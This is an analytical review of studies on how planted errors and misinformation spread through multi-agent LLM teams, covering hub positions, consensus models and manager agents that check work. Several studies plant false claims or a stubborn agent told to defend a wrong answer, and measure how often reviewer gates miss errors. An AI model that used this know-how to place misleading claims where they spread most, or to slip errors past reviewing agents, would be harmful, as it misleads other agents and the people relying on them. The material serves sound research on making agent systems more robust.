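Xie and colleagues compared the two positions directly in the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. When they planted the error in the manager or supervisor, the infection rate was 100 per cent in both. When they planted it in a worker, the rate was 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. The infection rate was therefore about six times as high when the error started in the hub in CrewAI, and about ten times as high in LangGraph.

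The worker figures do not fit the model, which predicts that a worker's error will also reach nearly everyone within a few rounds. One likely reason is that the model gives each sender a new, independent chance every round, so a hub that rejects a claim in round one will probably accept it by round four. A real manager that has decided a worker's report is irrelevant may keep ignoring it.

In a star, an error can pass from one worker to another only through the hub. The low worker figures therefore suggest that the manager's position as hub, which made a false notice in its own instructions so harmful, also let it keep a worker's mistake from reaching other workers. Removing the hub would remove both the spreading and the blocking.

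The hub's position may not explain all of the difference between seeding the hub and seeding a worker. In a team of four, one infected worker is 25 per cent of the agents. If the published rates are average shares of the team, even the seeded worker stayed uninfected in at least a third of the CrewAI runs and at least three-fifths of the LangGraph runs. LangGraph's supervisor chooses which worker acts next, so in some runs it may never have called on the seeded worker.

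A larger difficulty is that both hubs were managers, and the workers' job was to follow their directions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having many links from the effect of being in charge. The records agent has many links but gives no orders. Its errors might spread less than a manager's, but they might also meet less resistance, since the policy agent has no reason to question a delivery date. A test of informal authority would plant the error in a hub like the records agent. Two frameworks with small teams are also a narrow basis for a general rule.

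### Networks without a hub

The mesh results show that an error can spread widely without a hub. The codeword reached 98 per cent of the agents when every agent read all the others, and the false notice reached every agent in the two shared conversations. An error in a mesh has many routes to each agent, so it can spread without a central agent accepting it.

Hubs may still make matters worse. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared three networks of six agents that answered general-knowledge questions over five rounds, sometimes under attempts to corrupt the answers. The average cascade size was 2.1 in a ring, where each agent is linked only to near neighbours, 4.8 when all the agents were connected, and 5.6 in a "scale-free" network, where a few hubs have most of the links. "Scale-free" normally describes large networks. With six agents, it can mean little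 more than that one or two had many more links than the rest, so the gap between 4.8 and 5.6 is only modest evidence about hubs.

Niu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of neighbours alone, in three networks without hubs. They gave six copies of grok-4.3 a series of invented questions and planted a wrong answer in one copy. An average of 0.67 neighbours adopted the wrong answer when that copy had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which is one in three in every network. An error from a well-connected agent can therefore do more harm even if its neighbours trust that agent no more than any other.

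However, the constant rate of one in three resulted from the set-up. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and another for the planted answer, and always followed the higher one. Two of the six scores for the agents' own information were lower than the planted answer's. The experiment confirms that an error misleads more agents when more agents see it, but does not measure how easily agents believe each other.

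Extra routes can also help a workflow cope with faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied accidental faults such as lost, late or incomplete messages in more than 29,000 runs. When a fault occurred, a flat workflow still completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, while sequential and hierarchical workflows completed about 3 per cent. The flat design did better mainly because the agents that needed the evidence could still get it another way. About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate warning, but the share was 76.2 per cent when messages arrived with part of their content missing, because the receiver had no sign that anything was wrong.

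The payment agent in the refund pipeline has no second source for the delivery date. Access to the customer's message would give it one, though a made-up date in the message could also mislead it.

### Correcting an error late

Xie and colleagues also intervened at different steps in a workflow and counted how many rounds of contaminated material had built up by then. The average was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They conclude that a team becomes harder to correct as it goes on, because later documents depend on earlier ones. A late correction to the delivery date, for example, leaves in place a ruling, a payment and an email based on the old date.

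But the count would rise with time even if every correction worked immediately. It measures how much work someone would have to redo, not how likely the agents are to accept the correction. The result supports catching errors early, which is the purpose of the proposed claim-tracking software.

### An error that changes form

A codeword stays the same as agents copy it, but an error in a working pipeline usually does not. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, divide the life of such an error into four states. The refund pipeline has an equivalent for each:

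| State | Form of the error | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | A figure that a checker can compare with the source | The machine arrived on 1 April |
| Derived | A calculation based on the figure | Nineteen days have passed |
| Narrative | A statement that explains or concludes | The return is in time, so the shop owes a refund |
| Invisible | A conclusion that has passed review | The payment agent pays |

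Singh and Pawar's own pipeline wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculated changes and ratios, a writer agent turned these into prose, and a reviewer agent checked the result. Each agent read only the text from the one before it, so the reviewer could check for consistency but not truth. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher agent's output, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

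They then asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage, without showing it the source. It caught 72.0 per cent of the errors in the researcher agent's text, 60.4 per cent in the analyst's, 53.2 per cent in the writer's and 50.9 per cent in the reviewer's. The detection rate of a program that compared the numbers with the true ones fell from 91.9 to 67.1 per cent. At the end, 23.7 per cent of the errors went undetected by both methods.

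Some of this decline may be harmless. In a later run of the pipeline on another model, with no checks, 39 per cent of the planted figures no longer appeared in the final report. A checker cannot detect an error that the writer agent has left out. A chain can therefore lose errors by accident, because later agents do not use every figure they receive.

To measure how errors escape, Singh and Pawar placed an automatic gate after each of the first three agents. The gate compared numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next agent. They give the chance of escape as 24.6 per cent at the first gate, 48.3 per cent at the second and 89.3 per cent at the third. They treat the process as a Markov chain, in which an error's chance of escape depends only on its present state, and multiply the three figures:

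$$0.246\times0.483\times0.893\approx0.106.$$

The formula predicts that 10.6 per cent of the errors will survive, but 16.2 per cent did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and changes of format. A more basic problem is that the multiplication assumes each gate catches errors independently of the others. The three gates together caught 76.9 per cent of the errors, hardly more than the 75.4 per cent that the first caught alone, so an error that got past the first gate usually got past the others too.

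The 89.3 per cent figure also overstates how often errors escape the last stage. The widths of the confidence intervals indicate that each rate is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text at the third gate, which caught 10.7 per cent of the original total. Roughly 57 per cent of the errors that reached the third gate therefore escaped it, compared with about 26 per cent at the second gate. On these figures, errors became much harder to catch when they turned into prose, but not much harder when they turned into calculations.

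This makes it best to check a hub such as the records agent when it answers. The delivery date is still a raw fact at that point, and one check protects every agent that asked for it. Later checks have to find the date inside each reader's work. Singh and Pawar's comparison also suggests checking early, since 16.2 per cent of errors survived the early gates and 58.4 per cent survived a single check at the end. The end check was at a disadvantage, though, because no later agent could correct the errors it flagged.

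### Errors that nobody planted

All these experiments begin with an error the researchers chose, so they show how far an error can spread but not how often errors spread. Ordinary errors may fade. Jamshidi found that the rate of unsupported claims fell to 0.94 of its starting level over the rounds when nobody interfered with the agents, but grew under every form of attempted corruption.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement in chains where each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. Over three agents, a score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have lost some correct detail.

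The improvement may come from the models used rather than from the chain. The published average for each model exactly matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. If Llama makes fewer unsupported claims in any position, that alone would produce the same fall. A fair test would rotate the models through the positions. Access to the original question is still a plausible safeguard because it lets an agent start again from the task, which the analyst, writer and reviewer agents in Singh and Pawar's chain could not do.

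### Measuring how each agent responds

The model of Xie and colleagues gives every agent in a network the same $\beta$, although some agents probably question what they read more than others. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that measures each agent separately, and a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, to test it. The benchmark has 1,500 questions in ten settings. Seven cover subjects such as DNA and blockchain, and three require the agents to combine several documents.

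The researchers run each question twice, once normally and once with an added error, and score how far each agent's input and output change. For agent $v$ they fit two relations:

$$x_v^{\text{in}}=K_vf_v,\qquad x_v^{\text{out}}=M_vx_v^{\text{in}}.$$

The list $f_v$ contains the errors in the source material and in the messages that agent $v$ receives. The table $K_v$ describes how these errors combine in the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how much of the combined error appears in its output. An agent that turns an input change of 0.6 into an output change of 0.3 halves the error, and two such agents in a row leave a quarter of it. Multiplying these factors along each route through the pipeline and adding the results gives a prediction of the error in the final answer.

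Centrality scores depend only on the links, so unlike the values in $M_v$, they don't reflect whether an agent ignores bad answers or repeats them.

With three models from the Qwen family, the predicted ranking of set-ups from most to least affected agreed well with the measured ranking. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that ignored the agents in between. Across the ten settings, the average correlation was 0.81. Predictions of how large the effect would be were less reliable, with average errors from 0.02 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

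In the benchmark study, Yu and colleagues also put a factual error in the input that every agent reads, and accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the error to a single agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. A wrong answer from the records agent starts with one agent, but it could have a similar effect to the shared error if every agent needed the same fact. The study's averages do not separate central agents from peripheral ones, so they don't show whether this happens.

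The method could also help find the source of a fault. When the researchers disabled one agent, the method identified it 77 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a method that looked only at local changes. However, the disabled agent returned a placeholder instead of an answer, which is easier to notice than a believable wrong date. The language model that produced the scores behind the predictions was also given information about the planted error and told not to treat it as evidence.

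## Whether agents follow the best-connected agent

A false claim planted in a hub agent reaches more agents than one planted in a worker agent, but that doesn't explain why the others accept it. They might defer to the hub's position, its rank or its confidence. They might also run on the same model as the hub and lean towards the same answer without the hub's influence. In the star frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, every hub was also a manager, so the results can't separate these causes.

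### A theory in which position decides

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published *Reaching a Consensus*, a model of how a group comes to agree. Each agent holds an opinion in the form of a number, such as the probability that a shop owes a refund. In every round it takes a weighted average of the opinions it hears, including its own:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s trust in agent $j$. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and never change. If every agent can reach every other along the links, and at least one gives some weight to its own opinion, the group ends in full agreement on

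$$x(\infty)=\sum_i \pi_i\,x_i(0),\qquad \pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i w_{ij},$$

where the shares $\pi_i$ add up to 1. These shares are a form of eigenvector centrality, with each link weighted by trust.

Take a hub and four workers. Each worker gives half its weight to itself and half to the hub, and the hub gives a fifth to each of the five agents. If $h$ is the hub's share and $w$ a worker's, then $w=\tfrac12 w+\tfrac15 h$, so $w=0.4h$. Since $h+4w=1$, the hub's share is 1/2.6, or about 38 per cent, and each worker's is about 15 per cent. If the hub starts out certain that the shop owes a refund and the workers start out certain that it doesn't, their opinions move like this:

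| Round | Hub | Each worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The hub has two and a half times a worker's influence, but the four workers together still outweigh it because the hub gives weight to their answers. The records agent in the refund pipeline gives no weight to other agents' answers, so under DeGroot's rule it would never change its own. Every other agent would keep moving towards that answer, and the records agent would have 100 per cent of the influence.

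DeGroot's model describes the effects of trust but doesn't explain where trust comes from. Its weights can't be read off a consultation graph, because the graph records only that the policy agent read an answer, not whether it moved its view a fixed fraction of the way toward that answer each time.

### One prominent agent in a large crowd

A crowd can be more accurate than its members because their separate errors cancel out. Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when DeGroot averaging keeps this advantage. According to the summary in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), as a group grows, its shared opinion approaches the truth exactly when no member keeps a large share of the influence.

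If every agent starts with the truth plus an independent error of variance $s^2$, the group's final opinion has variance $s^2\sum_i\pi_i^2$, where $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s share in that opinion. The group is then as accurate as an equal average of $1/\sum_i\pi_i^2$ independent agents. For the five-agent star this number is 4.1, so the hub does little harm. But if the star grows and the agents keep the same rule, the hub's share falls only toward a third, and the number stays below 9 however many workers are added.

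This calculation assumes that all agents are equally well informed. In the refund pipeline, only the records agent has read the database, so giving the notifier equal weight on the delivery date would make the answer worse. A prominent agent makes a group less accurate when it has more influence than its information justifies.

Liu and colleagues also tested language models, giving 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B one clue each to a shared puzzle and putting a confident, wrong agent at the hub. Their program scored each source by its exposure and centrality, then divided each reader's attention according to a setting called attention width. If two sources score 0.6 and 0.4, a width of 1 splits the attention 60 to 40, while a width of 0.1 splits it 98 to 2. The program showed each reader only the sources that made up 90 per cent of its attention, so at a width of 0.1 the reader in this example would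 see only the higher-scoring source.

Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points, and the collapse also disappeared when the researchers removed the wrong source. So a group does badly when its members hear almost exclusively from one wrong agent. The experiment is weak evidence about whom agents would choose to believe, because the program made that choice for them. A prominent agent can also help. In a task where neighbouring agents had to pick different colours, groups of 50 had about 11 fewer clashes when the stronger models were at the centre than when they were at the edge.

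### A forecast that failed

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested DeGroot's forecast directly. They had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss each of eight topics, including bitcoin, veganism and remote work, for 80 rounds. Each agent began for, neutral or against and read only its neighbours' messages. The researchers prompted it to give its own previous view a weight of either 60 or 80 per cent and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. A separate model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

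The agents came to agree, but not on the opinion that DeGroot's formula predicted. The standard deviation of their opinions ended at 0.083 on average, after starting near 0.4 in the bitcoin discussions. The formula's typical error was 0.32, about a third of the scale. When the researchers sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the formula predicted the right category 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

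The topic affected where groups ended up far more than their starting positions did. Yazici and colleagues did 150 runs on bitcoin and veganism, starting with a large majority on one side. Groups could turn against bitcoin even after starting mostly in favour, while groups discussing veganism moved towards support. The researchers suggest that the model acquired these leanings in training.

The network did predict how fast the agents agreed. In DeGroot's model, disagreement shrinks each round by a factor of $|\lambda_2|$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, by absolute value, of the table of weights. Disagreement therefore halves in $\ln 2/(-\ln|\lambda_2|)$ rounds. For the five-agent star, $|\lambda_2|$ is 0.5, so disagreement halves every round. Yazici and colleagues measured halving times that closely followed this formula.

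The failed forecast is only a weak test of whether agents follow hubs, though. Most of the networks had random links, so few agents can have been much better connected than the rest. The starting positions in the main runs were also random, and the average of 20 random positions is rarely far from neutral. The experiment shows that the starting opinions did not last, but it doesn't rule out that a strongly central agent would have influenced the others.

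### A fit that succeeded

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model to agents that stay attached to their original beliefs. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language models in this form:

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}b_j(t)\Bigr].$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s current belief and $s_i$ is its original one. Stubbornness, $\gamma_i$, is how strongly the original belief pulls on the agent, and $\alpha_i$ is how much the agent resists changing its current belief. If $\gamma_i$ is zero for every agent, the equation reduces to DeGroot's.

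The researchers used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Groups of four to eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing a software tool, for ten rounds. After each round, every agent reported a probability for each option. The researchers told one agent to defend a wrong answer throughout.

Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation to the discussions afterwards; the agents did not use it themselves. It accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in beliefs, depending on the model and the type of question. An equation can fit existing data closely and still predict new data poorly, so they also fitted it to the discussion up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, where it accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation.

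They then put the stubborn agent in different positions in groups of six. They counted how many of the other agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions the group got right without interference. The rate was 65 per cent with the stubborn agent at the hub of a star, 33 per cent when all agents were linked, and 24 per cent with it at the edge of a star.

The equation predicts this order. Suppose each honest agent settles on a belief that is half its own original view and half what it hears. The stubborn agent then accounts for 58 per cent of the group's average opinion from the hub, 31 per cent in the fully linked group and 23 per cent from the edge. (These shares include its own opinion, so they are not forecasts of the success rates.)

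The workers read messages only from the central agent. They were not deferring to it because they recognised it as central, since none of the agents knew the shape of the network. In the fully linked group, each honest agent also read messages from four other honest agents, and the wrong answer was about half as successful.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies used their equations for different tasks, although Abedini and colleagues present their result as a success where DeGroot's model had failed. Yazici and colleagues made a forecast from weights written into the prompts before the agents spoke. Abedini and colleagues estimated the weights from the conversations, which is easier. One study ran for 80 rounds on matters of opinion, and the other ran for ten rounds on questions with a right answer.

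Stubbornness can also explain the failed forecast. Abedini and colleagues allow the original belief $s_i$ to include any leaning a model acquired in training, not just the stance its prompt assigns. If all the agents run on one model and share that leaning, then under the equation they all converge on it, from any starting position and in any network. Even a weak pull towards the leaning is enough. At an illustrative 5 per cent per round, the assigned stances keep 60 per cent of their weight after ten rounds but less than 2 per cent after 80. Disagreement still shrinks at nearly the speed DeGroot's model predicts. Yazici and colleagues found this pattern, and their conversations are public, so fitting the equation to them would test this explanation directly.

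DeGroot's model should then fit better on topics where the language models have no leaning, and one study suggests it does. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds. With fitted weights, DeGroot's model matched the DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, with a total squared error of only 0.0087. The total for Mistral Large was 1.10, the worst of the five models tested. The good fits are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because once all five agents agree and stop changing their opinions, any set of weights will reproduce those opinions.

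The studies are compatible. Agents move towards what they hear, but over a long discussion, a bias they all share can eliminate the effect of which agent was central.

### Confidence and shared models

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of seven agents with and without a hub. The agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had ruled true or false. In the groups with a hub, called stars, six workers sent their verdicts to the hub, whose answer counted as the group's. In the other groups, each agent exchanged verdicts with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4o, the best star reached 82 per cent accuracy and the best fully linked group 85 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the model alone.

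In the star, the workers never saw the hub's verdict, so they could not have deferred to it. The results show only which workers the hub agreed with. A GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81 per cent of its GPT-3.5 workers and 69 per cent of its GPT-4o workers, although the GPT-4o workers were more often right. Han and colleagues call this a same-model alignment bias. But two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes without communicating, so the hub might have agreed more with the GPT-3.5 workers even without reading their reports. To test this, the researchers would have to record the hub's verdict before it read any reports.

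The groups without a hub sometimes settled on a wrong verdict with high confidence, and did so more often when the agents had more neighbours and relied less on their own verdicts. Part of the reason is the rule that combined the verdicts, which weighted each one by the agent's stated confidence and added up the neighbours' weights instead of averaging them. If an agent calls a claim true with confidence 0.8, and its own verdict has three times the weight of a neighbour's, two neighbours who call the claim false with confidence 0.9 can't change its verdict, but six can. Extra neighbours would therefore increase conformity even if no agent found them persuasive.

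Setting self-reliance to its maximum avoids the problem, because the rule then ignored the neighbours, though the agents still read their reports. GPT-4o groups that became unanimous took an average of 2.9 rounds when every agent was linked to every other, and 5.0 rounds when each agent had two neighbours. The agents must have changed their own verdicts after reading the reports. The study cannot show whether they were swayed by their neighbours' stated confidence or by their reasons.

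### Hubs that never change their word

The naming game isolates the effect of an agent's position better because it involves no arguments, ranks or confidence scores. Two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran the game with 10,000 agents that had already settled on one word. They then replaced some with committed agents that always said the other word, and looked for the smallest number that would convert the rest at least half the time.

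Querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much, so the researchers used probability tables from an earlier study. The tables gave the chance that Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Phi-4 would say each word after any sequence of up to five meetings.

In a network with a few large hubs, the committed agents had to make up a median of 2.6 per cent of the population if they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if placed at random, and 35 per cent if they occupied the agents with the fewest links. The hubs look far more persuasive until one allows for how often they meet other agents. Each meeting uses one link, so an agent with ten times as many links has ten times as many meetings. The best-connected 2.5 per cent had about 55 links each, against an average of 8.6. A rough calculation from these figures gives the share of meeting places that the committed agents filled:

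| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Share of meeting places |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random | 16% | about 16% |
| Fewest links | 35% | about 17% |

The hubs' advantage almost disappears. The result depended on how much of the population's conversation the committed agents took up, and a hub is an efficient way to take up a lot of it. These figures are medians over very different cases, and in 27 conditions at least 95 per cent of the agents had to be committed. The game also has no true answer, and matching a frequent partner is sensible in it, whereas an agent could in principle check a delivery date.

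### Leaders and senior experts

The experiments in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) can be used to examine rank. The researchers had groups of three DeepSeek-V3 agents write research proposals on 20 topics, 50 times per topic. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains.

Groups in which a senior expert led two collaborators and told each what to work on had an average variety score of 2.29, compared with 3.09 for three senior researchers in a flat discussion. The senior label itself evidently does not narrow a group's ideas, since a separate test that varied the labels in flat groups found slightly more variety among seniors (3.02) than among juniors (2.89). Blunt instructions made no significant difference compared with open-ended ones.

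In the transcripts, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61 per cent of the leader-led sessions and with disagreement in fewer than 1 per cent. Their contributions also stayed closer to the leader's opening than contributions in a flat junior group did to the first speaker's. But the leader had assigned the collaborators their subjects, so some of this was agents following instructions.

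The evidence that the flat senior group outscored the leader-led one is mixed. Another comparison in the paper implies a score of only 1.66 for the flat group, which would put it below the leader-led one. Pooling the proposals from all 20 topics also ranks the leader-led groups higher, at 6.93 against 5.57. But in new runs at two other settings of the models' randomness, the flat group was ahead again, by 3.39 to 2.79 and by 3.45 to 2.79.

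The score also compares proposals from separate sessions, so it doesn't measure deference within a session. If copies of the same model lead all 50 sessions and suggest similar directions each time, the proposals will look alike. Chen and colleagues found some support for this by giving each of the three agents a different model. The leader-led score rose from 2.29 to 2.62, although this test covered only five topics and the rise could be due to chance. Flat junior groups gained nothing on those five topics, but in a larger test on all 20 their score rose from about 2.75 to 3.40. Mixing models can therefore add variety even without a leader.

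The experiment also does not fully separate rank from position. In the flat senior group, all agents had the same rank. The experiment did not include a group of juniors with one senior who could not assign work and was not guaranteed the first turn.

### Which causes the evidence supports

There is good evidence that an agent's network position affects whether others follow it, as long as position means how much they hear from it. Agents that could not see the network still followed a stubborn hub when it was the only agent they heard, and in the naming game the number of meetings explained nearly all of the hubs' advantage. None of these experiments shows agents trusting another agent because many others consult it. Agents in Papachristou and Yuan's experiments mildly preferred well-connected partners, but this was when choosing whom to link to, not whom to believe.

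Strong evidence supports shared model bias as a cause of agreement between agents, and this bias can override the effect of an agent's position in the network. But agents that agree for this reason aren't deferring to each other. If the policy agent and the records agent would misread an order in the same way, a log of their exchange would look as if one had adopted the other's reading, even though neither had influenced the other.

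The evidence that rank labels sway other agents is mixed. The label "senior" had little effect when every agent had it, but *Belief in Authority* found that expert roles did sway other agents. Chen and colleagues' leader had more than a label, because it could assign work. The evidence for stated confidence is weaker still, because Han and colleagues built confidence into their voting rule and Abedini and colleagues' stubborn agent also argued its case. The evidence for refusing to change an answer is stronger. Refusing was enough to convert other agents in the naming game, where no agent could express confidence.

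In the refund pipeline, the number of agents that consult the records agent therefore matters less than how many other sources each of them has. The policy agent receives only one delivery date, from an agent that never revises its answers. It would probably accept that date just as readily if no other agent consulted the records agent.

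## Manager agents that catch errors and manager agents that approve them

The policy agent accepts the delivery date because the agent has nothing to check it against. One remedy is to add a manager agent that reviews each answer before another agent acts on it. A manager is a hub, and a false claim planted in a hub spreads widely. But a manager that receives every worker's report can compare the reports and stop a mistake before it reaches other agents.

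### The case for a central check

The strongest figures in favour of a manager come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which found that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and agents under an orchestrator by a factor of 4.4. The study tested up to nine models on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Of the 260 configurations, 180 were on the first four benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget.

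In the "independent" teams, three agents work on a task without communicating, and an aggregator joins their outputs end to end without comparing the answers or taking a vote. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator divides the task among three workers, runs up to five rounds, and cross-checks their reasoning before it combines the results. The experiment therefore compares having a manager to having no check at all, rather than to a low-compute check such as a majority vote.

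The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the text in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. They don't measure how often agents were wrong either. A failure rate could not have risen 17-fold, because single agents already failed more than half the tasks. When Kim and colleagues divided a team's failure rate by a single agent's, they got factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their published results imply average failure rates across the six benchmarks of about 54.5 per cent for a single agent, 56 per cent for a team with an orchestrator and 62 per cent for independent agents. The team with an orchestrator thus failed about six percentage points less often than independent agents, but slightly more often than a single agent.

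It is also unclear what the extra work in the independent teams consists of. Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in those teams, since their agents do not coordinate. The amplification factor also did not help predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of a team, such as its overhead. This is weak evidence against the factor, because they used the same value for a given type of team on every benchmark, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other differences between the types.

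### Why checking lowers the error rate

The mechanism is easier to defend than the figures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a task split among $n$ agents, each of which gets its part wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole task fails if any error survives. If a manager catches each error with probability $d$, an agent's part ends up wrong with probability $p(1-d)$, and the team's failure rate relative to a single agent's is

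$$A=\frac{1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n}{p}\le n(1-d).$$

If three agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, a team without a check ($d=0$) fails 2.7 times as often as one agent. If a manager catches three-quarters of the errors, the factor falls to 0.73, so the team is more reliable than one agent. The model cannot produce a factor of 17.2 for a team of three, because the factor $A$ cannot exceed the number of agents.

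The model also assumes that a manager is equally likely to catch any error. The breakdown by type of error in Kim and colleagues suggests otherwise:

| Type of error | Independent agents | With an orchestrator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 24.1% | 8.3% | 66% |
| Contradicting itself or its premises | 16.8% | 9.1% | 46% |
| Numbers that drift through rounding or conversion | 23.2% | 18.3% | 21% |

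A manager can notice an omission or a contradiction by reading the workers' reports side by side, but it has to redo the calculation or return to the source to find a wrong number. The records agent's wrong date is like a wrong number, because nothing in the other agents' work contradicts it.

### Tasks that suit a manager

The orchestrator was most useful in financial analysis, where one worker could read company filings while another searched the news. The success rate rose from 34.9 per cent with a single agent to 63.1 per cent with the orchestrator. However, independent agents reached about 55 per cent on the same benchmark, so about 20 of the 28 points could be gained without any checking.

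In the Minecraft tasks, success fell from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent under an orchestrator. These tasks often took a few simple steps, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the item. The orchestrator gave one worker the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages that contained no new information.

Agents can also check each other without a manager. Teams of three agents that debated each other's answers did better than teams with an orchestrator in the web, office and Minecraft tasks, and slightly worse in finance and software repair. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in the web tasks, teams with an orchestrator did better when the stronger models were the workers than when a stronger model was the orchestrator. If that holds elsewhere, a capable manager cannot make up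 for poor work from the agents under it.

### The power to send work back

An orchestrator plans, assigns and checks work, so comparing orchestrated teams with independent agents cannot isolate the effect of any one task. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) varied the manager's power to reject work and require a worker to revise it. The agent teams wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops from product listings and customer reviews. A Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer and a Critic worked in turn, while a Manager passed the work along. The Manager could only comment in the flat teams, but could return work for revision up to twice in the hierarchical teams. Each kind of team wrote one report per laptop, with the same language models in the same roles.

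Five models then judged every report without an answer key. They wrote an analysis before scoring each report from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Clarity combined structure, coherence and conciseness, while utility combined practical recommendations, analysis of causes and strategic depth. A program separately compared the technical specifications in each report with the listing.

| Measure | Flat | Hierarchical |
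|---|---|---|
| Utility (1–5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Strategic depth (1–5) | 4.70 | 4.56 |
| Conciseness (1–5) | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Share of listed specifications reported correctly | 100% | 99.7% |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Average length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |

Letting managers send work back did not improve any measure of quality and used 50% more tokens. Scores for utility and clarity were slightly lower, by about a tenth of a point each. All five judges favoured the flat teams on utility, but the result for clarity was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out any one of three judges. Two people also compared the reports for 20 laptops, with inconclusive results. Excluding ties, they chose the flat team's report 21 times out of 39, and one of them usually preferred the hierarchical team's.

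The hierarchical teams' first drafts matched the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and hedging. After the Manager sent work back, the Writer typically kept 88 per cent of the old draft and added words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues interpret this as compliance: the Writer softened its claims instead of reconsidering them. However, the difference is about two hedging words per report, and some of them may have been warranted because the laptops had only about ten reviews each, which is weak support for a confident business recommendation.

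The two kinds of team differed in more than authority. The hierarchical Manager read everything the team had written, while the flat Manager read only the latest contribution. A flat run also ended when the Critic finished, so the Writer never acted on the Critic's comments. The experiment therefore compares an unrevised draft with one that the Writer had usually revised, and cannot separate the effect of being ordered to revise from the effect of revising. A flat team whose Writer was free to revise after reading the Critic's comments would provide the missing comparison.

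Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager with this power is worthwhile when it can verify something and harmful when it can only give an opinion. Their results bear mainly on the harm, because both kinds of team reported the specifications almost perfectly and the Manager had no factual errors to catch. Their support for the benefit comes from other work, such as OrgAgent, a layered system that outperformed flat teams on reading questions with checkable answers. Their own Manager did receive some evidence from a tool that measured how closely a claim resembled the stored reviews and listings, but a claim can resemble a review and still be a poor basis for a business decision.

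### A coordinator that assigns without checking

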